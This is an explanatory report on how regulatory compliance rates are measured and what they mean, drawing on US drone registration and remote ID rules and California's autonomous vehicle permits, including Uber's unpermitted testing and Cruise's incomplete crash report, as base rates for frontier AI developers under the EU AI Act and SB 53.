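# How often firms comply with new technology rules, and what that suggests for frontier AI

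## What a compliance rate measures

Regulatory compliance means meeting the legal requirements that apply to an activity. A compliance rate is the share of those subject to a rule who pass a specified test of compliance at a specified time. Legislators, regulators and researchers use such rates to judge whether a law has changed what firms do.

The first laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are too new to have a long compliance record. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require these companies to publish documents about their models, and SB 53 also requires them to report serious incidents. Older rules for drones, self-driving cars, crypto firms, website cookies and hiring software do have a long record, and their compliance rates offer a starting estimate, or base rate, of how AI developers will respond. But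 the people who compiled those rates counted different things in different ways, so readers need to know what each rate measures before comparing them.

Regulators who lack measurements of compliance have often relied on a rule of thumb attributed to Chester Bowles, who headed the US price-control agency during the Second World War. It holds that 20% of a regulated population will always comply, 5% will try to evade the rule, and the other 75% will comply as long as they expect the 5% to be punished. Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, traced the remark to its source and found no research behind it. Bowles was describing private motorists under a wartime ban on pleasure driving, not firms, and put the dishonest share at 2 or 3%. Coglianese contrasts the rule of thumb with a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate that perhaps as many as 75% of major polluters violate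 their environmental requirements every year.

### The denominator and the test

The correct denominator for a compliance rate is the eligible population, meaning everyone the rule binds. Regulators often do not know how large it is. In *Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007), the EPA's Office of Inspector General reported that the agency's enforcement office knew too little about the firms it regulated to calculate their compliance rates. The Inspector General also looked at five programmes in other federal agencies, in areas from workplace safety to trucking, and all five had faced the same problem.

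The number of firms counted as compliant depends on whether the test is for formal or substantive compliance. Formal compliance means doing the visible act a rule requires, such as registering, filing or publishing. Substantive compliance means meeting the content of the rule, through an adequate filing or conduct that matches the rule.

In an invented industry of 100 firms, a new law requires firms above a certain size to file a safety plan. Fifty firms are above that size, 40 of them file a plan, and 10 of those plans contain what the law requires. Someone who has only the industry's membership list will report 40 filings from 100 firms, or 40%, which is not properly a compliance rate because half of those firms did not have to file. Someone who knows which firms the law covers will report 40 out of 50, or 80%, which is the rate of formal compliance. Someone who also reads the plans will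 report 10 out of 50, or 20%, which is the rate of substantive compliance.

Real compliance rates vary just as much with the test used. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles 2022), by a former head of EPA enforcement, describes the roughly 7,000 largest dischargers of waste water in the United States, which must report their own violations. Between 2013 and 2021, 72% to 75% of them reported at least one violation in any given year. The share reporting violations that meet the EPA's definition of "significant" has been between 20% and 25% for many years. Giles also points out that partial compliance is more common than outright defiance. For example, a firm may install pollution controls but run them intermittently, or take samples in the wrong places. Anyone calculating a single rate must decide which of these partly compliant firms to count as compliant.

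In the invented industry, an outsider could look up which firms were large enough to be required to file a plan. Many technology rules instead give firms scope discretion, meaning the freedom to decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Suppose the law covered only firms whose software "substantially" affects safety, and each firm made that judgement privately. An outsider would see only that 40 firms filed and 60 did not. Formal compliance could then be anywhere from 40%, if all 60 were in scope, to 100%, if none were. This range assumes that every firm that filed was required to. If ten of the 40 filed out of caution, and 50 firms are in scope as before, the true rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

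New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. The law applies only if the software's output carries enough weight in the hiring decision, so two employers using the same product can have different legal duties depending on how each describes its process. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and be withholding it as a legal precaution. It may also have posted the documents where nobody can find them, or have sent the required notice to applicants privately. The study uses the term "null compliance" for a missing disclosure when an outsider cannot tell whether the firm is violating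 the law or is not covered by it. Researchers can then count the firms that comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance.

### How people measure compliance, and which way each method errs

Giles argues that the only trustworthy ways to measure a whole population's compliance rate are to check a random sample or to check everyone, or very nearly everyone. Most published figures use neither method.

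Inspections and audits examine conduct closely, but inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. Giles gives the example of a state with 1,000 facilities that picks 100 suspicious ones to inspect and finds 25 in violation. Because nobody inspected the other 900, the state's true violation rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%. Targeted inspections therefore tend to overstate violations when their results are read as a rate for the whole sector. Visits that a firm expects tend to understate them. Van Rooij and Rorie, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (2021), note that a business may clean up for the inspector, who then records an untypical day. Auditors paid by the firm are a further risk, and *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found fabricated data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors.

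Random inspections avoid the selection problem, but they take money and inspectors' time. In the early 2000s the EPA tried them in three sectors, with between 67 and 214 inspections in each, and found violation rates of 34%, 49% and 61%. The inspections cost more than $300,000 and took inspectors away from sites they had reason to suspect. They showed what share of firms were violators but identified only the violators in the sample. The EPA concluded that it could not do this across the many sectors it regulates.

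Registers and self-reports are cheaper, but both can overstate compliance. A register shows exactly how many firms signed up but not how many failed to, so it overstates compliance when someone mistakes it for a list of all eligible firms. Self-reports tend to overstate compliance too, because firms are least likely to volunteer their worst violations. States may also fail to pass reports on. An EPA review found that states had sent the agency only about 8% of the health-related violations of the lead rule for drinking water that they were supposed to report. Giles compares 2008 figures for smaller water dischargers, where states that supplied data on each facility showed a serious violation rate of 60%, while states that sent only a summary reported 18%. These were different states with different facilities, so the gap does not measure under-reporting alone, but the EPA rejected the idea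 that the second group was really doing so much better.

Automated scans check large numbers of websites or files for a visible sign of compliance, such as a consent banner or a published report. They can cover almost a whole population. But they can miss a document in an unexpected place, which understates formal compliance, and they can also count a worthless document, which overstates substantive compliance. Human searchers make both kinds of error too. For *Null Compliance*, trained students searched employers' websites for bias audits. Only 31% of the records they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports, and emails to the employers later produced two more that the search had missed.

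Surveys ask firms directly whether they comply. *Validity Concerns about Self-Reported Surveys on Rule Compliance* (2021) groups the errors in such surveys into misinformation (the respondent doesn't know what the firm does), misunderstanding (the respondent misreads the question) and misleading (the respondent lies). Lying pushes the rate up, since few firms falsely confess to breaking the law. A manager who has misunderstood the rule can also report compliance in good faith. Much of what is known about European data protection rests on self-reports. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed 125 empirical studies and found that most of the evidence was either self-reported or already public.

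Sensor data record conduct as it happens, without relying on anyone's account. Their usual error is to miss violations. The United States had 27 national monitoring sites for toxic air pollutants in 2019, and most ambient air monitors run only every third, sixth or twelfth day, so violations out of range or on other days can go unrecorded. *Null Compliance* also cites work that found biased air-quality readings where local politicians influenced where the monitors were placed. Sensors also tend to count events rather than firms. If one operator makes a thousand lawful flights and another makes a single unlawful flight, the violation rate is 0.1% per flight and 50% per operator.

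### Firms that leave the market

A compliance rate normally covers only the firms present when the count is made. If some have left because of the rule, the rate can change without any remaining firm changing its behaviour. In the invented industry, 40 of the 50 firms in scope file. If the other ten shut down or move abroad, formal compliance rises from 80% to 100%. If instead ten of the filers leave because they find the duty too expensive, the rate falls to 30 out of 40, or 75%.

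Leaving a rule's scope can also be a way to comply with it. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the city's law. That employer would have no audit to show, so a search of its website would find nothing to distinguish it from an employer that ignored the law. For these reasons, a compliance rate measured after a new rule is much more informative alongside the number of firms that were in scope before the rule and the number that left.

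### Why a firm complies: the deterrence model

The standard account comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield in other activities. For a firm that cares only about money and is neutral towards risk, this reduces to a simple condition. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the regulator detects a violation and imposes a penalty, and *F* the size of the penalty. The firm complies when

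*c* < *p* × *F*.

If compliance costs $200,000 and the fine is $10 million, a 1% chance of detection makes the expected fine $100,000, and the firm saves money by ignoring the rule. At 5% the expected fine is $500,000, and compliance is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 2%. A legislature could also make compliance cheaper at 1% detection by raising the fine above $20 million, because the expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally thought a change in the probability had more effect than a change in the punishment, and that no prominent theory explained why.

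A firm's decision to comply depends on the chance of detection and the penalty it expects, not on the statutory maximum. If it expects to settle for $500,000, compliance pays only if it sees at least a 40% chance of detection. A firm also can't lose much more than it has. With $3 million in assets, its expected loss at 5% detection is $150,000, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the $10 million fine no longer deters it. *The Role of Information in Policy Implementation* (Andarge, 2020) points to another assumption, that the regulator can identify every firm it regulates. If it can't, and firms know this, a firm may reasonably set *p* close to zero.

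The model leaves out a lot, including ignorance and ambiguity. A firm that has never heard of a rule doesn't calculate whether to comply with it, and Coglianese suggests that this ignorance becomes more likely as rules accumulate. An ambiguous rule lets one firm argue that it is out of scope and leads a more cautious firm to comply with a duty it may not have.

Reputation can also encourage or discourage compliance. Some firms comply to look better than their competitors, but publishing an unflattering audit can damage a firm's reputation and give evidence to other regulators and private litigants. Those risks are a drawback of complying, even though compliance budgets don't list them. Some companies also have business plans that depend on pushing the limits of the law. Coglianese mentions early Uber and certain cryptocurrency companies, and cites the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and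 Jordan Barry, who call the strategy "regulatory entrepreneurship". The firm goes ahead and hopes that regulators won't enforce the law against it.

Capacity is the omission with the most direct evidence from AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 papers, more than 120 of which mentioned that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines that left time only for surface-level evaluations, and some feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies. A higher *c* doesn't fully capture these problems, because a large fine does not supply trained staff by the deadline. A firm in this position may want to comply but manage only the formal part.

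### Five kinds of duty

Laws impose different kinds of requirements, and some are easier to comply with and to check than others. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as distinct proposals for AI. Dividing requirements into five kinds is more useful for comparing compliance rates.

Registration requires a firm or person to tell the regulator that they exist and to supply some basic details. Registering is simple, but anyone who skips it is missing from the list the regulator would use to look for them. Where registration works, it also provides the denominator for calculating compliance rates for every other duty.

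Licensing requires firms to get permission before they operate, and it also demands more of the state. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work by Guha and colleagues, says that a licensing scheme for AI would need a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluation before market entry, which would take months or years to set up. It also warns of a disproportionate burden on less-resourced companies, so firms leaving the market are a particular concern when reading licensing figures. The share of applicants that obtain a licence is of little use without the number of firms that withdrew, never applied or carried on without one.

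Conduct rules govern how a firm behaves, for example by forbidding it to track website visitors before getting their consent. There may be no document to check, so someone has to observe the behaviour. Disclosure duties require a firm to publish something or give it to the regulator. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether the document exists, if they know which firms had to produce it, but judging whether it is adequate takes expertise and often facts that only the firm has.

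Incident reporting rules require a firm to notify the authorities when something goes wrong. The correct denominator is the number of reportable incidents, which outsiders rarely know, so a firm with an empty record may have had no incidents or may have failed to report them. An older US federal rule on bacteria in drinking water gave suppliers a reason not to report. A supplier that reported contamination had to notify the public within 14 days, while one that failed to report had to disclose the lapse only in a year-end notice. According to Giles, some suppliers chose not to report. Government auditors later found that missing monitoring was a strong predictor of health violations.

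The main cases combine these duties in different ways:

| Rule | Main duties |
|---|---|
| US drone rules | Registration; a conduct rule on broadcasting identification in flight |
| US autonomous vehicle rules | Licensing through state permits; incident reporting for crashes |
| Crypto rules in the EU and Britain | Licensing |
| European cookie rules | A conduct rule on consent; disclosure to visitors |
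| New York City's hiring-algorithm law | A conduct rule requiring an annual audit; disclosure of the results |
| EU AI Act, training data | Disclosure of a summary |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of a safety framework; incident reporting |

Several of these laws impose more than one duty, and a firm or individual can meet one while neglecting another. A drone owner might register and then fly without broadcasting, or an AI developer might publish a safety framework but fail to report an incident. Li and colleagues criticise evaluations of European data protection law that treat a finding about one mechanism, such as consent, as a verdict on the whole regulation. The same caution applies to judging compliance with these laws from a single duty.

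## Drone registration and remote identification in the United States

Since December 2015, most people who fly a drone in the United States have had to register with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since September 2023, they have also had to fly drones that broadcast an identity, except at certain designated sites. Registration requires an online form and five dollars, while broadcasting requires equipment that may be built into the drone or that the owner may have to buy and attach. The FAA applies both rules to largely the same owners, so drones allow a comparison between a rule that takes almost no effort to follow and one that can take some.

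These rules mostly bind individuals. In February 2020 the register held about 1.1 million recreational registrations and 400,000 commercial ones, according to a report by the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit that advises government. The FAA sent that report to Congress with its own *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Hobbyists have no legal department or investors pressing them to register, and the FAA has no list of everyone who owns a drone. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are few and well known. Drone compliance rates are therefore better evidence of how a large, scattered population responds to a rule than of how a large company does.

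### The registration rule and its interruption

The FAA issued its drone registration rule on 16 December 2015, as shops were selling large numbers of cheap drones for Christmas. The agency's paper-based system for registering aircraft could not have handled so many registrations. The rule covers drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. Owners give a name, a postal address and an email address, mark their registration number on the drone, and renew every three years.

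On 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule as it applied to model aircraft, the legal category that covers hobbyists' drones. The court applied the plain wording of a 2012 law, which said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". Congress restored the requirement that December in its annual defence bill. For about seven months, hobbyists, who made up most of the population subject to the rule, did not have to register their drones. Any compliance rate for 2017 therefore depends on the month in which it was measured.

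### Why nobody knows the registration rate

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of how many owners were complying, which NAPA carried out. NAPA found that the FAA did not track non-compliance and had not assigned any office to do so. The FAA's forecasters did estimate that the number of drones owned by hobbyists was 40% higher than the number of recreational registrations. They based this estimate on information from a consumer electronics trade body, a market research firm and a model aircraft club's survey of its members.

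NAPA based its estimate on that figure. If 1.1 million registrations correspond to 40% more drones, hobbyists own 1.54 million, and 440,000 drones have no registration of their own. The FAA attributed half of that gap to people who own more than one drone, and between a quarter and a half of it to non-compliance. That leaves 110,000 to 220,000 drones whose owners had not registered as required, or 7% to 14% of the hobby fleet, which implies a compliance rate of 86% to 93%.

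The fairly high range depends on how the FAA divided the gap, and NAPA gives no data to support that division. The division matters because the two groups of owners register differently. A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone, while a commercial operator registers each aircraft. Dividing registrations by drones sold therefore gives 20% for a fully compliant hobbyist with five drones, but 100% for a surveying firm that registers all five of its drones.

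Later evidence suggests that multiple ownership is common enough to make the calculation unreliable. The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, based on an email survey that ran from January to March 2025, found that hobbyists who flew mostly outside the designated sites owned an average of 2.5 aircraft each, while those who flew mostly inside them owned an average of ten. At 2.5 each, the 1.1 million registrations of 2020 would cover 2.75 million aircraft, far more than the 1.54 million that the forecasters believed hobbyists owned in total. The higher figure is no better as an estimate of the fleet, because many of these aircraft weigh too little to need registration and keen flyers may be more likely to answer a survey. But multiple ownership alone could account for the entire gap, so the gap does not show how many owners failed to register.

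The FAA's survey also can't show how many people failed to register, because the FAA invited only people on its registers. It sent 97,857 invitations, and 24.3% of recipients replied. Their answers show that the registers are a poor guide to who is flying and why. Among respondents from the commercial register, 36% had flown only for fun in 2024 and another 8% had not flown at all.

A proper compliance rate requires the number of drones in use, which nobody knows. Manufacturers keep unit sales confidential, and no market forecast counts every home-built drone. Drones that stay in their boxes do not need to be registered, and some others may drop out of use quickly. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by ASSURE, a university research alliance working for the FAA, reports that its sensors generally detected a given drone within a single calendar month and seldom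 afterwards, though some owners may have flown elsewhere. The FAA's estimates of the hobby fleet in 2023, which the report reproduces, range from 557,300 in the low case to nearly 1.8 million in the base case, so the choice of estimate can change the compliance rate by a factor of about three.

For commercial drones, the FAA assumed that everyone registered. NAPA doubted this, citing an FAA figure of more than 600,000 commercial drones sold in 2016 alone, although only about 400,000 were registered in early 2020. However, NAPA took the sales figure from the text of the 2015 rule, so it must have been a forecast. The comparison shows that the FAA could not safely assume full compliance, but it does not give the actual compliance rate.

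### Lapsed registrations

The numerator can also be misleading if it counts everyone who ever registered, because registrations expire. Suppose 100 hobbyists register and 60 let their registrations lapse after three years. The running total is still 100, although only 40 registrations are valid. Some of the 60 will have stopped flying, and others will be flying unregistered.

This seems to have distorted the official totals. In 2021 the FAA told Congress that more than two million owners had registered by that January. In April 2025 the agency's policy office gave ASSURE a much smaller total of about 871,000, made up of 456,169 recreational registrations and 415,095 commercial ones. The recreational figure was less than half of what it had been in February 2020. ASSURE noticed odd changes in both series after December 2022 and thinks the FAA probably changed how it counts. Removing lapsed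 entries would produce this kind of fall, and is a more likely explanation than half of all hobbyists giving up, because the FAA's forecasts show no such collapse.

The 2020 registration total is 71% of the 1.54 million hobby drones in NAPA's calculation, and the 2025 total is 30%. Neither figure is a compliance rate, but a commentator could quote either as one. When Congress asked for measures of the level of compliance, the FAA itself answered that it tracks registrations every week and that each one is an act of compliance.

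The evidence on why people fail to register is a little better. Nobody NAPA interviewed thought the $5 fee deterred owners, and NAPA blamed ignorance of the requirement. Few manufacturers mentioned it on or inside the box, and online marketplaces often left it out of their listings. The FAA once considered making retailers register each buyer at the point of sale, but manufacturers thought this too onerous. In terms of the deterrence model, complying cost almost nothing, so owners who stayed off the register either did not know they had to register or did not expect anyone to check.

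### What a sensor saw near Daytona Beach

A team led from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University directly measured how people flew drones around Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida (Wallace, Robbins et al., 2020, *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems in Controlled Airspace*). Drone pilots need permission to fly in the controlled airspace around such an airport, and most get it within moments from an automated system called LAANC. The FAA divides the area into a grid and sets an altitude ceiling for each square, from zero close to the runways up to 400 feet further out.

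The researchers used a passive receiver to detect drones made by DJI, which then had roughly three quarters of the American consumer market. The receiver ran for 30 days in August and September 2019, with a break while the team protected it from Hurricane Dorian. The researchers then requested the FAA's approval records and compared them with the flights they had detected. They counted a flight as authorised if an approval was active for that square at that time.

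The receiver recorded 271 usable flights, and the researchers could match only 19 of them, or 7%, to an approval. The other 93% did not necessarily break the law. Some pilots held individual waivers or approvals covering the whole area, which the matching would miss, and one busy operator with such a permission could account for many of the 252 unmatched flights. Other pilots may have launched from the square next to the one they had named. The matching could also count unapproved flights as approved, because an approval does not identify a particular drone and any drone in the right square at the right time counted as a match.

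The FAA had opened the automated system to hobbyists on 23 July 2019, three weeks before the study began. Until the law changed, hobbyists had only needed to notify the airport, and the researchers suspected that many were still following the old rule. The 7% therefore covers only one site in the first weeks of a new procedure, and the true share of authorised flights was probably higher.

The finding on height is more reliable because it does not depend on matching records. Wallace and colleagues found that 93 of the 271 flights, or 34%, went above the ceiling for their square. Even pilots with an area-wide approval had to stay below that ceiling, although a waiver might have allowed some of these flights. In 39 cases, the drone exceeded the ceiling by less than 100 feet, which the researchers did not consider especially dangerous. They were more worried about the 41 flights above 500 feet,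 where a drone is more likely to encounter a crewed aircraft.

### Remote identification

Remote identification, or remote ID, works like a number plate. During flight, the drone broadcasts by radio a unique identifier, its position, height and speed, the time, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can look up the owner, and it shares the name with police and security agencies on request.

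Owners can comply by buying a drone with the equipment built in, attaching a broadcast module to one without it, or flying only at sites where the FAA has waived the requirement, which are mostly the fields of model aircraft clubs and schools. The requirement took effect on 16 September 2023. Four days earlier, the FAA had announced that it would not enforce the requirement for six months, because modules were scarce and the agency had a backlog of applications for exempt sites.

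The best official figures date from mid-April 2025, thirteen months after that grace period ended. The FAA gave ASSURE the number of registrations with remote ID equipment on record and the percentages with built-in equipment and with modules. The counts for each type below are calculated from those percentages.

| Registrations, April 2025 | Commercial | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 415,095 | 456,169 |
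| Built-in equipment | about 168,700 (41%) | about 106,000 (23%) |
| Add-on module | about 38,900 (9%) | about 33,100 (7%) |
| No equipment on record | 207,430 (50%) | 317,003 (69%) |

Built-in equipment makes up almost four fifths of everything on record. Registrations without built-in equipment are a fairer test of the module route, and about 16% of the commercial ones and 9% of the recreational ones list a module. Most owners who needed a separate purchase to comply therefore left no record of having made one.

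These rates are probably too low, because a registration with no equipment on record doesn't necessarily mean that the owner is breaking the rule. The owner may have stopped flying, or may fly only at exempt sites. In the FAA's survey, 16% of recreational respondents made at least nine tenths of their flights at such sites. Other owners have a drone that broadcasts properly but have never entered its serial number. ASSURE thinks this is common, since its sensors suggested that most people were flying newer models with built-in equipment. For the same reason, the register can't provide a compliance rate for drones with built-in equipment to compare with the module figures. It shows only that built-in equipment accounts for most of the recorded compliance.

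A count by Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, points the same way for a much narrower group of drones. Published on the Rupprecht Law website, it uses equipment records that he checked in December 2025. It covers only drones on the FAA's traditional aircraft register, which issues tail numbers, from four makers whose products he deals with daily (DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos). Many of them appear to be crop-spraying machines. The count leaves out the online register that most drone owners use. Rupprecht tested whether the serial number on each registration began with a code belonging to approved built-in equipment or to an approved module.

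Of 7,459 registrations, 4,630 had no built-in code, and only 18 of those (0.4%) carried a module code. The other 4,612 aircraft, 62% of the total, appear non-compliant. The test uses registration records rather than broadcast signals, so an owner who fitted a module but registered the airframe's serial number would fail it. Rupprecht suspects that many owners registered the airframe's number because they assumed the manufacturer had dealt with remote ID. He invites readers to check his spreadsheet for mistakes. Crop spraying is usually a business, so these registrations are the closest thing to evidence about firms in the drone record, and they give no sign that firms fitted modules more readily than hobbyists did. Rupprecht wants the FAA to stop approving models until the manufacturer has built in the equipment, which would move the duty from thousands of owners to a few manufacturers.

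Remote ID has also produced better data on how people fly. ASSURE placed receivers near several airports between November 2023 and November 2024. At Columbus, Indiana, 218 of 409 flights in the controlled grid (53%) went above the altitude ceiling for their grid square. All of these drones were broadcasting their position, so their pilots were meeting one duty while apparently breaking another. Some pilots may have had special permission, and small excesses may be measurement error, since the rule allows the reported height to be off by 150 feet. Counting individual radio messages instead of flights puts 72% of the activity above the ceiling, but that method gives extra weight to models that send up to 16 messages a second when the rule requires one.

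A remote ID receiver cannot measure compliance with the broadcasting rule itself, because it doesn't detect drones without remote ID. The device used at Daytona Beach in 2019 instead picked up signals that DJI drones sent whether or not a rule required them to. In 2021 the FAA postponed publishing compliance trends until remote ID was in place, because it expected remote ID to be a much better way to detect violations. Remote ID is much better for detecting violations such as flying too high, provided the drone is broadcasting.

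### Enforcement

In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the FAA polices drones. GAO staff interviewed inspectors at 11 FAA district offices and one state or local police agency near each. The inspectors said their most useful reports of unsafe flying came from the police. But in nine of the 11 areas, the police said officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA. Only about half of the inspectors regularly contacted police forces to explain what to do. The GAO did not choose the offices at random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole country.

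The FAA also had trouble tracking its own drone cases, because its main inspection database did not sort cases by type of aircraft and staff had to search for them by keyword. The GAO concluded that the agency had not identified the data it needed to tell whether its approach was working. It recommended that the FAA identify those data, train its inspectors and tell the police what it expected of them, and the FAA agreed. Between May 2019 and April 2020, the agency logged more than 3,700 contacts with law enforcement, from single conversations to briefings for more than 150 people.

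Penalties for not registering have been light. The FAA says it generally responds to an unregistered flyer with "remedial counseling" about the rules. It reserves fines for high-profile cases, such as a drone that interferes with a crewed aircraft or flies near a large crowd. NAPA found that the agency had taken few compliance actions against people who had not registered. An owner who ignores the rule is therefore unlikely to be caught, and one who is caught will usually just be advised to register, which costs five dollars.

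NAPA expected remote ID to bring many more cases and urged the FAA to test whether its enforcement staff could handle them, but the agency declined. By 2025, the system's physical limits were a more obvious constraint than staffing. According to ASSURE, a receiver picks up a drone from about three nautical miles away in a town and seven in open country, and the United States has no consolidated network of receivers. Where no receiver is in range, the broadcast goes unrecorded, so buying a module does not make a pilot any easier to trace.

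## Autonomous vehicle permits and crash reporting in the United States

The companies that run self-driving cars in California are much easier to watch than drone owners. There are only a few dozen of them, and their cars drive on public streets with license plates and easily visible sensors. They are also more like frontier AI developers than hobbyists are, because they are businesses. California requires these companies to hold permits, and a federal order requires them to report crashes. Almost every known operator has obtained its permits, but compliance with crash reporting is worse and much harder to measure.

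### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers as a service.

The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial use. In April 2026 it tightened the rules for moving from one permit to the next, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. At each testing stage it must complete 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

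The California Public Utilities Commission issues pilot permits and deployment permits, both for service with a driver and for service without one. Companies on pilot permits may not charge fares, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, from the trade newsletter Road to Autonomy. In the summer of 2026, Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, ran the only paid robotaxi service in the state. It provided about 315,000 trips a week in June.

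Permission can take months. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, applied to the CPUC for driverless deployment in November 2021 and received approval in June 2022, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In January 2026, Waymo sought approval for a new vehicle model and for a passenger safety plan covering a larger service area. The CPUC approved both on 14 August, 198 days later (CPUC 2026). For a company racing its competitors, that delay may be a greater burden of compliance than any fee.

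### Counting permit holders against operators

In March 2025, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* listed 30 companies with permission to test with a safety driver, six with permission to test without one, and three with permission to deploy. The Verge Today (2019) reported that the state had 65 permitted companies in December 2019. The number of permits more than halved, but this doesn't indicate falling compliance, because a company that closes, merges or stops testing no longer needs a permit.

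Road to Autonomy names five companies with CPUC permits in 2026: Waymo, Nuro, Tensor, WeRide and Zoox. Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi", with a human driver at the wheel and no autonomous passenger permit. California's regulators take the view that the permit rule does not cover Tesla's service, which makes the rough compliance rate for robotaxis five out of five. If the rule does cover it, the rate is five out of six, or 83%.

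This count would miss a company that had never applied for a permit, because the list of operators comes largely from permit records. But a robotaxi company would find it hard to stay hidden, since it has to advertise for passengers and send distinctive cars past the police every day. In the deterrence model, its chance of detection is close to one. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) also describes new ways for the DMV to find violations. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can demand information from manufacturers about unpermitted operations. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue notices of traffic violations by autonomous vehicles, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

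Some truck developers complied by staying out of California, which did not allow autonomous vehicles above about 10,000 pounds until April 2026. Before then, they could test on public roads only in other states. By August, Aurora and Kodiak had received California permits to test heavy trucks with a driver, according to Lockridge (2026).

### Uber's week without a permit

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a testing permit. Each car had an employee in the driver's seat. California law defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without active physical control or monitoring by a human. Uber argued that the permit rule did not apply to its cars because a person still had to monitor them constantly. It compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature for which the state required no permit.

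The DMV rejected the argument and told Uber the same day to stop testing until it had a permit. It pointed out that 20 manufacturers already had one. If Uber was the only company testing without a permit, the compliance rate that day was 20 out of 21, or 95%.

Uber kept testing for a week, until the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of its cars on 21 December, saying the paperwork had not identified them as test vehicles. Unregistered cars cannot legally use public roads, so the DMV could end the tests without first proving that Uber's software met the legal definition of autonomous. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2017 it obtained a California permit for two cars.

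The application fee was only $150, so cost does not explain Uber's refusal to get a permit. Permit holders also had to report crashes and how often safety drivers had to take over from the software, and these requirements may have mattered more to Uber. The refusal fits the pattern of regulatory entrepreneurship, but Uber misjudged how quickly the state would act and how little it needed to prove.

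Uber's departure would have brought California's compliance rate back to 100%, but the company kept testing elsewhere. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### Cruise and the incomplete crash report

Cruise held every permit it needed on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

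Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had intended to rely on the video to show regulators what had happened. Poor internet connections had interfered with some of the showings, and staff had not described the dragging aloud.

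Cruise also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. It complied formally by submitting an initial report and a follow-up, but both left out the dragging, the most important fact about the crash. Counting permits or reports filed would not have revealed this violation.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. The CPUC then suspended all three of Cruise's passenger permits, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver and still appears among the permit holders in MOVEMNT's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*.

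In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Losing its driverless permits hurt Cruise far more, since it could no longer run its main service in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the permit suspension was probably not the only cause.

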